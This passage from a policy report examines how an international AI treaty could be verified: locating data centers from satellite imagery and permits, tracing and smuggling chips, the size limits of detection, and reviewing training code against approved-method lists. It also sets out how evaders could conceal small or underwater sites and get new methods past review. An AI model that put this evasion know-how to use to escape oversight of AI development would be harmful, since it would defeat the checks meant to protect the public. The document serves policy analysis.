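Meters also work only at sites that inspectors know about, and finding other sites is a separate problem. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) proposed outside sensors as one of six largely independent layers of treaty verification, but warned that much of the technology had not yet been built or properly tested. The chip-level experiments have since done some of that testing.

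Even a perfect power meter would detect training, but not whether that training was dangerous. Training a permitted model could produce the same regular rise and fall in power use as training a forbidden one of the same size, and the electricity use of an AI system inventing better training methods would look much like that of a chatbot answering customers.

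## Finding real data centers and tracing chips

Private researchers already find AI data centers without access to power meters or the right to inspect sites, and their work takes little knowledge of how to train a model. They have shown how much of the world's AI hardware outsiders can locate when most owners aren't hiding it. Chip smuggling and illegal bitcoin mining give some idea of what changes when owners try to hide their hardware.

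### From a rumor to a power estimate

Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, keeps a public database of AI data centers. According to its *Methodology*, a search usually starts with a company announcement, a news report, a social media post or an older list. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They then matched the buildings there to those at a known Amazon site in Indiana. They found other sites by accident. A search for a Meta site in Ohio also turned up an Amazon site and a Microsoft site.

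In a satellite image, three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American company normally needs a local permit for them, and the paperwork often lists their number and power. The researchers use AI tools to search permit databases.

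Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives a good idea of the power supply:

**computing power supply = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ overhead**

The overhead accounts for heat from other equipment, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the water flow through the towers as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. The researchers estimate the number of chips from the power supply and what they know of the owner's recent purchases.

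The researchers expect their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. Larger errors can come from misidentifying equipment. They once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of its size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, and the cooling formula doesn't cover it. Avoiding such mistakes requires knowledge of industrial cooling but not of AI research.

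### How much hardware they have found

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, used Epoch's data to study how well governments could enforce an AI treaty. They report that Epoch had identified sites holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and had traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

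The 20.2 million figure probably counts H100-equivalents rather than chips, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google about 5 million H100-equivalents and calls that roughly 25 percent of the world total. The 15 percent seems to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, published in November 2025, when 13 American sites held about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. That 2.5 million would be only 12 percent of 20.2 million. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), Epoch removed about 1 million double-counted H100-equivalents in April. If Koopmanschap and Barten took their figures before that correction, the untraced remainder is closer to 3.5 million.

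Epoch AI has since found much more, and its *AI data centers* put coverage at 44 percent of global AI compute, across 86 sites, in September 2026. By 3 December the estimate had risen to 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent, and the database now lists 99 sites. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s. The method also works in China, at least for a site that the owner has disclosed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for computing.

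The other half of the world's AI compute isn't necessarily hidden, since Epoch prioritizes large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Epoch also expects to have missed many sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant amount of compute.

Epoch can estimate what it has missed because chip makers publish their revenue, which independently indicates roughly how much hardware exists. Someone looking for forbidden research ideas has no such total to compare with.

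### Following chips through company accounts

Tracing chips to their owners is mostly accounting. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers make up about half of its data center revenue. Researchers use analysts' estimates to divide that half among the companies, then check the result against each company's spending on equipment.

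Sometimes two sources give nearly the same figure for power use per chip. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, disclosed that it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of power capacity in 2024. Assuming it retired none of its older chips, that works out to 1,472 watts per chip, including the equipment around it. Epoch's calculation from hardware specifications gives 1,454 watts.

But "traced" here means assigned by estimate, since nobody followed individual chips to a building. Epoch estimates that Google's own custom chips amount to between 3.1 million and 4.5 million H100-equivalents, so thousands of them could disappear without visibly changing the total. Epoch has no complete breakdown of owners for roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute. Even with an accurate list of owners, inspectors would still have to find out where each company kept its chips.

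### What a satellite image can settle

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company statements with satellite images. In October 2024, Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and images from the time are consistent with this. On 21 April 2025, the company said that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork seems to have been only nearing completion in August.

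The other case is the first Colossus site in Memphis, where xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. Aerial photographs from the spring of 2025 showed 35. Residents complained, and xAI began removing the extra turbines. By October, a satellite image showed 12, within the permitted 15. Residents caught the violation by counting turbines and comparing the total with the permitted number, much as inspectors would check a declared site.

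The study is more cautious about finding unreported sites. It focuses on data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and warns that even these may look too generic to find from scratch. Satellite images also don't show the chips inside. Its author, a trained imagery analyst with years of experience, considers this training a barrier for newcomers. So the work does need expertise, but that expertise wouldn't help anyone build a dangerous AI system.

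Cost also limits an open-ended search. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the study. At the lowest price, a single pass over China's 9.6 million square kilometers would cost about $144 million, which is a lot for a nonprofit but affordable for a group of governments, some of which have their own satellites. Someone would then have to examine the images and follow up on every ordinary building that looked suspicious.

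### Where detection weakens

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the size at which each method stops working. They rate satellites as reliable above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. They base this on Joshua Clymer's 2025 test of a program that classifies buildings in satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5 to 3.2 megawatts).

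Four sites are a very small sample, since a program that caught half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten also give no false-alarm rate, which matters a great deal in a search of a whole country. Recognizing a data center in a given image is easier than finding one without knowing where to look, which may be why the Federation of American Scientists sets its practical limit five to ten times higher.

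The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's ratings of three methods for sites of different sizes, measured in H100-equivalents.

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| Electricity records | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |
| Any of these, if the owner is hiding the site | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |

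Cooling equipment explains most of the pattern. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 2,000 square meters of floor space and a large cooling plant, often a row of tall towers on the ground. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. But the country has nearly six million commercial buildings, so that 3 percent is still well over 100,000 buildings. Analysts therefore have to check the size and arrangement of the towers and look for generators and a substation.

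A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 fits in a 12-meter container and needs only ordinary air conditioning. More detailed photographs wouldn't help much, because little about these sites looks unusual.

Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller data centers. A data center draws roughly constant power day and night, but so do cold-storage warehouses, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the country, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. Worldwide, an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers are above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts. Searching for smaller data centers therefore means looking for a weaker signal and checking more innocent sites. Electricity records can still help alongside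 satellite images, because they may show that an ordinary-looking building uses an unusually large amount of power.

A site's visibility depends on its power, so better chips make a site with the same computing ability harder to find. Epoch's figures imply about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt of power supply for computing at Colossus 2 and about 480 at the Huawei site. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 8 megawatts with Colossus 2's mix of chips and 21 with Huawei's. The 8-megawatt site would be below the size at which Clymer's program worked.

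Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if owners were hiding their sites, nobody could rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that this range is very uncertain because researchers have hardly studied deliberate hiding, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than the public can.

### How long a small site would need

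An evader can make up for having fewer chips by running them for longer. The time a training run takes is:

**time = operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)**

On the draft treaty's assumption, each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| H100-equivalents | 10²² operations | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 2,000 years |
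| 100 | 28 hours | 116 days | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | 116 days |

The draft treaty bans runs above 10²⁴ operations. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could break that limit in 12 days and still be too small for satellites to pick out. Even 100 chips in a container could do it in four months. The smallest site that satellites reliably detect is more than 600 times larger than the largest cluster the treaty allows to go unmonitored.

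*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, two plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare with the draft treaty, set a much higher limit, banning only runs above 10²⁷ operations. An evader would need about 32,000 H100-equivalents running for a year to reach that, compared with about 32 for a limit of 10²⁴. Satellites could therefore help greatly in enforcing a ban at 10²⁷, at least against an evader who wasn't hiding the site well, but would be almost no help at 10²⁴. By this arithmetic, the methods need a limit above about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to ensure that a year-long violation requires a site of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents. But a limit that high may permit dangerous systems, particularly as algorithmic progress lowers the compute they require.

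Chip accounts can't fill the gap either. Koopmanschap and Barten think better tracing would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A cluster of a million H100s could perform 10²⁷ operations in less than 12 days. The missing chips are almost certainly not all in one place, but the accounts alone can't show that.

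### Why hidden sites are the weak point

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the compute needed for a violation falls, inspectors will lose the ability to find hidden sites before they lose control of declared sites or new chips. At a declared site, inspectors monitor every chip and can cut the power as a last resort. New chips depend on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies make the memory. Governments could track each chip from the factory to a declared site, and could halt production if tracking failed.

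Neither kind of control depends on how large a cluster an evader needs. Lower compute requirements might make a secret chip factory possible, but the factory would be bigger and easier to find than the data center it supplied. Hidden sites become harder to distinguish as they shrink, and nobody can shut down a site that hasn't been found. The two researchers add that the eight proposals they reviewed focused more on monitoring declared sites than on finding hidden ones.

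The argument depends on chip tracking working as designed. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether it is technically possible, not the legal and commercial obstacles. Tracking would also cover only chips made after it began. If it worked, inspectors would have to search for hidden hardware only once, when the agreement started, but by then there would be a lot of it. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, chips sold in the latest year make up about 60 percent of all the compute ever sold, and each further year without tracking multiplies the stock that inspectors would have to find by about 2.5.

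### Under water

A hidden site might also be where satellites can't see it. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) assessed a seabed facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which they estimate would draw 150 to 200 megawatts. Microsoft's experimental underwater data center, which operated off Scotland from 2018 to 2020, drew 0.24 megawatts.

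They think power and cooling would be manageable and that repairs would be the main obstacle. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, 100,000 chips would have one every half hour, and technicians often have to fix them in person.

The assessment found that an underwater data center would be most likely to be detected during construction and maintenance. Only about 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay cables that carry enough power. Satellites can track these ships and the shipyards that would build the containers. A finished site would be much harder to detect, because its heat would usually disperse before reaching the surface and sensors would need to be fairly close to pick up its sound. Teague and colleagues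 conclude that a well-funded state could build an underwater site, but that a hidden site on land would be easier. They still recommend that intelligence agencies keep watching for underwater sites.

### Smuggled chips

The smuggling of AI chips into China is the closest real parallel to an evader acquiring forbidden hardware. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total AI compute. That would fill 66 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each, or more than 40,000 clusters of 16.

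Nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents appear in indictments and investigative reporting, about 45 percent of the median estimate of the total and 19 percent of the highest. In one 2026 case, American prosecutors accused several employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of having already shipped at least $500 million worth of Nvidia servers to China, and possibly up to $2.5 billion. At the draft treaty's price of about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, $500 million would buy about 16,000, enough for 1,000 clusters of the largest size the treaty leaves unmonitored.

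Trade records also contain possible signs of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used government, trade and company records to identify three likely routes to Chinese users, including direct purchases by universities and research institutes.

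Researchers for CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips in China on three online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though the researchers called the data patchy and probably unreliable. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024.

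Procurement records are thus good for detecting large-scale smuggling but much worse for measuring it. None of these investigations required knowing how to train a model, and none relied on electricity use. The totals also didn't show which buildings the chips ended up in. A treaty with chip tracking would probably do better than export controls without it, because investigators could ask why a particular chip was missing instead of inferring the loss from sales figures. Smugglers under export controls mostly had to avoid one government, which couldn't inspect buildings in China. A treaty that gave inspectors access to those buildings would make smuggled chips easier to find, but a government that protected the smugglers would make them harder to find again.

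### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin mining is a better test of power signals. Miners run specialized computers around the clock, so like AI data centers they use a lot of electricity at a steady rate. China ordered them to shut down in 2021. Its government controls the main electricity companies and could inspect any building in the country, advantages that no international inspector would have.

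The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of Bitcoin mining from where miners appear to connect to mining pools, which combine the work of many machines. China's share fell from more than 40 percent in the spring of 2021 to zero in July and August, then returned to about 22 percent in September and was still 21 percent in January 2022. Nobody could have rebuilt that much capacity in a month, so the center concluded that many miners had probably kept working in secret and disguised their location. The estimates of zero were therefore probably wrong. Reuters reported in November 2025 that one industry estimate put China's share at around 14 percent.

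If the bitcoin network drew roughly 10 gigawatts in early 2022, a fifth of it used about 2 gigawatts, as much as 200 10-megawatt sites. So a strong electricity signal didn't end the mining, even in a country that could read the meters. The authorities may have noticed the mining, however. Some local governments had surplus electricity to sell and may have chosen to tolerate the miners, in which case the failure was in enforcement.

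The comparison also overstates how easily large AI projects could survive a ban. Mining machines work almost independently, so their owners can scatter them among many small buildings. Frontier training depends on fast connections between chips, which makes it much harder to divide up. The comparison is closer for a cluster of 16 or 100 chips, because each cluster would use less power than many ordinary businesses.

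Undiscovered cases are missing from every record of this kind. Epoch's database lists only sites somebody noticed, Clymer tested his program on data centers he already knew about, and the smuggling figures start from shipments that were discovered. Comparing two independent lists can give an estimate of how many cases are missing. Suppose customs officers know of 100 smuggling operations and journalists know of 80, and 40 operations are on both lists. The journalists have found 40 percent of the operations the officers know about. If they have found the same share of all operations, there are about 200 in total, including 60 on neither list. But both groups are likely to miss the best-hidden operations, so the true total would probably be higher than 200, and comparing the lists can't show by how much.

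## Research that leaves little physical trace

Satellites, power meters and chip sales records can reveal work that uses a lot of hardware. Large training runs use a lot of it, but the research that makes those runs more efficient often doesn't. The fewer chips people need to develop a new method, the more of that research these physical signals would miss.

### What past innovations cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) was the first attempt to measure this. It lists 36 pretraining innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total number of operations used to train every model in the original paper's experiments. Where a paper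 described its hardware, Barnett also recorded how fast that hardware was.

The table shows five of the 36. The last column uses the draft treaty's assumption about the speed of 16 H100s, the largest cluster the treaty would allow without monitoring.

| Innovation | Purpose | Operations | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 42 minutes |
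| Rotary position embedding (2021) | Tracks the order of words | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 100 minutes |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up the transformer's main calculation | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 11 hours |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Balance a model's size against its training data | 1.05 × 10²³ | 76 days |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several words at once | 3.85 × 10²³ | 9 months |

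Half of the innovations would have needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train its 2019 language model GPT-2, and about half used hardware no faster than eight H100s. Scher estimates that training GPT-2 took around 10²¹ operations, which 16 H100s could perform in about 17 hours. Eight H100s draw 5.6 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric car charging at home, and Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster of that size.

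The two halves overlap only partly. Nine of the innovations took almost no calculation, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so their inventors needed only a few steps to confirm that they worked. But many of these nine are methods for dividing training among large numbers of chips, and testing them required that many chips. One used the equivalent of 50 H100s and another nearly 480. By Barnett's figures, only about a third of the innovations clearly met both conditions. Barnett has no hardware figure for 13 of the 36, and ten of those took more than 10²² operations, so the share developed on eight H100s or fewer may well be below half.

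The computation used to develop each innovation is also rising. Excluding the nine innovations that took almost no calculation, the number of operations per innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew by a factor of about 2.1. Falling chip prices explain only part of this growth, because computing performance per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s, which would be much harder to hide than a single server.

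However, the trend describes what researchers used, and people with more chips tend to run more experiments. Barnett expects that researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. Counting only published experiments, on the other hand, understates the computation needed, because it leaves out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. Even if failures multiplied the computation for a 10²¹-operation project by ten, 16 H100s could still finish it in about a week. The catalog also omits improvements to later stages of training and methods that AI companies keep secret.

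### Whether small experiments reveal good ideas

A cheap experiment helps an evader only if its result holds up in a larger model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how the benefit of a new method changes with scale. If the old method uses C operations to reach some level of performance, they write the new method's cost as:

**operations with the new method = C ÷ f(C)**

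Here f is the gain. A gain of 10 means the new method needs a tenth of the compute. Earlier estimates mostly treated f as a single number, but Gundlach and colleagues let it depend on C.

Researchers trained small language models with and without various improvements. Most individual changes gave less than a twofold gain, and these gains seemed to stay about the same as the models grew. The exception was the transformer, whose gain over the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, was 7.9-fold for an easy performance target and 29-fold for a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute of typical notable models in 2023, the researchers estimated a 352-fold gain. The Chinchilla scaling laws added another factor of 3.7. Together, the two advances account for 88 percent of the progress the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

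The owner of the largest unmonitored cluster could already get nearly all the gains that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to scale, because the 2023 figure assumes 1.3 × 10²² operations, which 16 H100s could perform in about nine days. Their finding would help a detector only if the next big advances need much more compute than the last ones did, so that an evader with few chips would miss most of the benefit.

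Small experiments can also mislead. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published advice on how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. The advice was wrong, partly because their models were too small, and the Chinchilla researchers corrected it using about 10²³ operations. Scher cites reports from industry that many ideas do well in small tests and poorly in large ones. A secret group with eight chips might pursue several ideas without knowing which would work at larger scale.

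Small experiments can also make a method look worse than it would at a larger scale. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested several improvements on language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two methods that reduce the work of comparing words with one another had efficiency gains of 0.52 and 0.67 on the smaller model, where 1 would match the original design. On the larger model, the gains were 0.96 and 0.93, almost level with the original. Anyone testing only the smaller model would probably have dropped both methods.

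Three other improvements, which Sanderson and colleagues class as independent of scale, had a combined gain of 3.5 on the smaller model but only 1.8 on the larger one. These methods may therefore also depend on scale, but help smaller models more. Two model sizes and short training runs are too little evidence to tell. The experiment does show that small models can benefit from new methods, which would suit an evader with few chips.

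A method can take little compute to discover and be visibly good at small scale, yet be far more valuable at large scale. The transformer is the clearest case of a method whose benefit grows with scale, but its inventors developed it with 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on eight chips of the time, whose combined speed was less than a tenth of an H100's. Sanderson and colleagues estimate from the original experiments that even at this scale it matched rival translation systems with 20 to 50 times less compute.

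Important methods also may not have to favor large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for Gundlach and colleagues' finding, namely that researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because developers kept making their runs larger. If so, a lasting limit on compute could steer research toward methods that suit small clusters, a shift Barnett considers plausible.

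The relevant measure for a treaty is how quickly the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability falls. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of general progress ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At the higher rate, the compute needed for an ability would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² operations in less than 14 months, compared with more than four years at the lower rate. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mostly to compute, but finds that the compute needed for modest levels of ability fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period studied. Whatever its effect on the most advanced models, research can evidently reduce the compute needed for existing abilities by a large factor.

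### How much a detector has to understand

If physical signals miss much of this research, a detector needs other evidence. Scher lists 28 mechanisms for enforcing a research ban and groups them by what they target, such as covert projects or declared organizations. The mechanisms also differ in how well the detector has to understand AI research.

| Understanding needed | Mechanisms | Number |
|---|---|---|
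| Little or none | Whistleblowers, interviews, lie detection, sting operations, search warrants, intelligence on known suspects, intelligence to find unknown ones, records, signed statements of compliance, software that monitors employees, secure workplaces, outreach to researchers, public orders from leaders, restricting chips to approved models, stopping the spread of capable AI systems, stopping the spread of algorithms and data | 16 |
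| Some | AI review of an organization's code, review of training code for new methods, review of training data, monitoring of what AI systems write, monitoring of what chips do, resident auditors, tests for unexplained gains in ability, checks on chip design software, checks on chip factories, preventing the development of AI systems that can do AI research | 10 |
| A lot | Review of research plans in advance, review of results before publication | 2 |

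The sorting is approximate, and some mechanisms need more skill to set up than to run. Operating a chip that runs only approved models takes no judgment, but somebody has to decide which models are incapable of forbidden research. Scher says all current ways of making sure of this have serious weaknesses.

The first group of methods relies mainly on people. Scher models whistleblower rewards on an American program for reporting financial crimes, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Financial investigators could look for chip rentals and unusual hiring. Search warrants could turn up written evidence, because researchers usually benefit from keeping notes on their experiments.

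Interviewing researchers is more practical because relatively few people can do frontier research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are essential. Fifty interviewers who each saw two people a day could interview all 5,000 in ten weeks. Interviewers who knew the field could ask better questions, but they would not need to be able to make discoveries in it.

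Small secret projects are less likely to be exposed by their own members. If each member had a 2 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others, a project of 100 people would have an 87 percent chance of exposure within the year. A project of eight, the number of people who wrote the transformer paper, would have a 15 percent chance. If AI systems take over the research, there may be even fewer people to report it.

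Politics may also prevent inspections. The draft treaty allows short-notice inspections of suspected sites, but only if the Executive Council agrees by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a similar right to short-notice inspections, which the inspected country cannot refuse, but according to Scher no country has ever used it.

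When research leaves little physical trace, reviewers have to forecast where it will lead, which Scher considers inherently difficult. But advance review is useful even if they forecast badly, because honest researchers would be less likely to break the rules by accident, and anyone caught doing unregistered work would find it harder to claim a misunderstanding.

### Comparing code with a list

The middle group matters most for a capped detector, and its best example is the review of training code. To enforce the draft treaty's list of approved methods, a reviewer would check the model's design, the rule for adjusting its parameters and the way the program divides work among chips. The reviewer would flag any part that had no matching entry on the list.

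The reviewer needs to know what each approved method looks like in code, but not whether an unfamiliar method works or why. A spelling checker similarly flags any word missing from its dictionary, whatever the word means. Unlike someone inventing a method, the reviewer does not have to make a good guess about what will improve a model or run experiments to test it.

Matching code is still harder than matching spelling, because two programs can look different and do the same thing. Thirteen of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalog are more efficient ways of doing mathematically equivalent calculations. No general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent, for much the same reason that none can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Inspectors could avoid the problem by approving specific code instead of general ideas and rejecting anything else. Comparing the text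 would then be easy, but developers would need new approval for every repair.

A list of code would also be incomplete without settings and data. The Chinchilla researchers revised how much training data a model of a given size should receive. That change requires different numbers but no new code, so a reviewer who compared only the code would have missed it. Baker and colleagues count such settings as part of the training code that inspectors should examine. Better training data can also make a model more capable, and Scher thinks it may be hard to define which data improvements an agreement forbids. One option is to limit the amount of AI-generated text in the training data.

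Because the list is simple, it forbids harmless new methods along with dangerous ones. Suppose developers propose 1,000 new methods in a year and ten would significantly advance frontier AI. A reviewer using the list would stop all 1,000, including 990 harmless ones. A reviewer who forecast the effect of each method and was right 80 percent of the time would stop only 198 harmless methods, but would let two of the ten dangerous ones through.

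Some of the blocked work would be valuable. Gundlach and colleagues note that several of the changes they tested had little effect on efficiency but made training more stable and reliable. Blocking them would hurt a hospital training a large diagnostic model. Under the draft treaty, the list doesn't apply to runs below 10²² operations, so most small academic projects could try new methods as long as their research wasn't restricted.

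### A method found on eight chips

Suppose a small group discovers a training method that cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three. The work uses 10²¹ operations, which takes 35 hours on eight H100s at the draft treaty's assumed speed. Owning the chips is legal, and no meter or satellite monitors them. At this stage, the group is most likely to be exposed by a whistleblower, an interview or an intelligence agency already watching one of its members. If the group works at a declared AI company, software on its work computers or an AI system that reviews the company's code might also detect the project.

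The group then wants to train a large model. Its eight chips would need four years for 10²⁴ operations, while a declared data center with 10,000 H100s would need 28 hours. Scher therefore expects covert researchers to want to use monitored clusters. They would have to submit their training code, and a reviewer who compared it with the list would find a part that didn't match. The reviewer could stop the run without knowing that the method was three times as efficient.

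Inspectors would also have to check that the submitted code was the code that ran, for instance by rerunning part of the job. A power meter would not help, since the operator had declared a training run and the meter would show one.

If the reviewer missed the new method, inspectors might still detect it by testing the finished model. The model would perform as if it had used 3 × 10²⁴ operations. But *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that developers already differ by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they need to reach the same ability. A threefold gain would not stand out unless inspectors could compare the model with earlier ones from the same developer.

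If the group trains only at a hidden site, nobody reviews the code, reruns the job or tests the model. Scher acknowledges that reviewing training code cannot prevent training at hidden sites. The detector has to rely on informants, intelligence and searches, which don't depend on its knowledge of AI research.

Even then, the review at declared sites has helped by keeping the group away from the big clusters. A hidden site with 16 H100s would take 625 times as long as the 10,000-chip data center to do the same work. With the new method, the hidden site could match an ordinary 10²⁴-operation model in about eight months instead of two years, and sooner if the group found further improvements. The method might save less time if it worked best at large scale.

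### Deciding what to forbid

All of this assumes that an agreement has defined which research is forbidden. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls a direct ban on dangerous AI development currently intractable, because people understand the dangers too poorly, and targets large training runs instead. A research ban has no equally convenient substitute target. Baker and colleagues argue that inspectors should be able to check rules that refer to measurable properties of models, data and code, which would include "use only these methods" but not "do nothing that would lead to superintelligence".

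The draft treaty uses both kinds. Its restricted research includes training methods that would "significantly increase" an AI system's abilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed to build one. Deciding whether a new idea meets either description requires predicting its effects. The draft also exempts research on particular applications if it does not advance general abilities, but it can be hard to tell at first whether it will. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer and tested it mainly on translation. Another entry in Barnett's catalog, a way of breaking words into smaller pieces, came from a 2015 paper on translating rare words, and both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use it.

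Scher and colleagues would give the difficult decisions to a division of the treaty organization. It would sort restricted research into work that may continue under monitoring and work that is prohibited, answer researchers' questions about the boundary between the two, and redraw that boundary as the field changed. Each country would also set up a secure channel for reporting accidental forbidden discoveries. The division would need experts who understood new research well, but an AI reviewer could work from the rules they wrote.

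The skill a detector needs depends partly on what the agreement bans. A broad ban on new training methods is easy to apply but stops a lot of harmless research. A ban on only the dangerous methods spares that research but requires a detector with much better judgment.

Scher doesn't settle what an agreement should forbid and is uncertain how easy a ban would be to enforce, seeing reasons for both optimism and pessimism. Several of the mechanisms need substantial development before anyone can use them, and Scher ranks their costs and benefits only informally. Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, depending on how seriously people took enforcement. Given 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies, that would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500 people still doing the research.

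## Projections: a capped detector against evaders helped by AI

If Scher's guess is right, the equivalent of 50 to 500 people would go on doing frontier research under a ban. They would have AI systems to help them, because the draft treaty leaves existing models in use. This suggests an argument that a capped detector must eventually lose:

1. Sub-threshold AI can already do a useful part of AI research.
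2. Evaders use it to find better training methods.
3. Better methods lower the compute needed to build a dangerous system.
4. The site that evaders need shrinks until nobody can find it.
5. The detector, held at a fixed level of ability, cannot improve enough to follow.

Barnett's *The Closing Window* makes a large part of this case, though it is about whether governments could still halt AI development rather than about detectors in particular. It lists 15 developments that could take that ability away, and rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. If one consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous system, limits on compute would probably become unworkable.

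### How much research AI already does

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research staff were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from AI agents for every day they worked. But people still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. A person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

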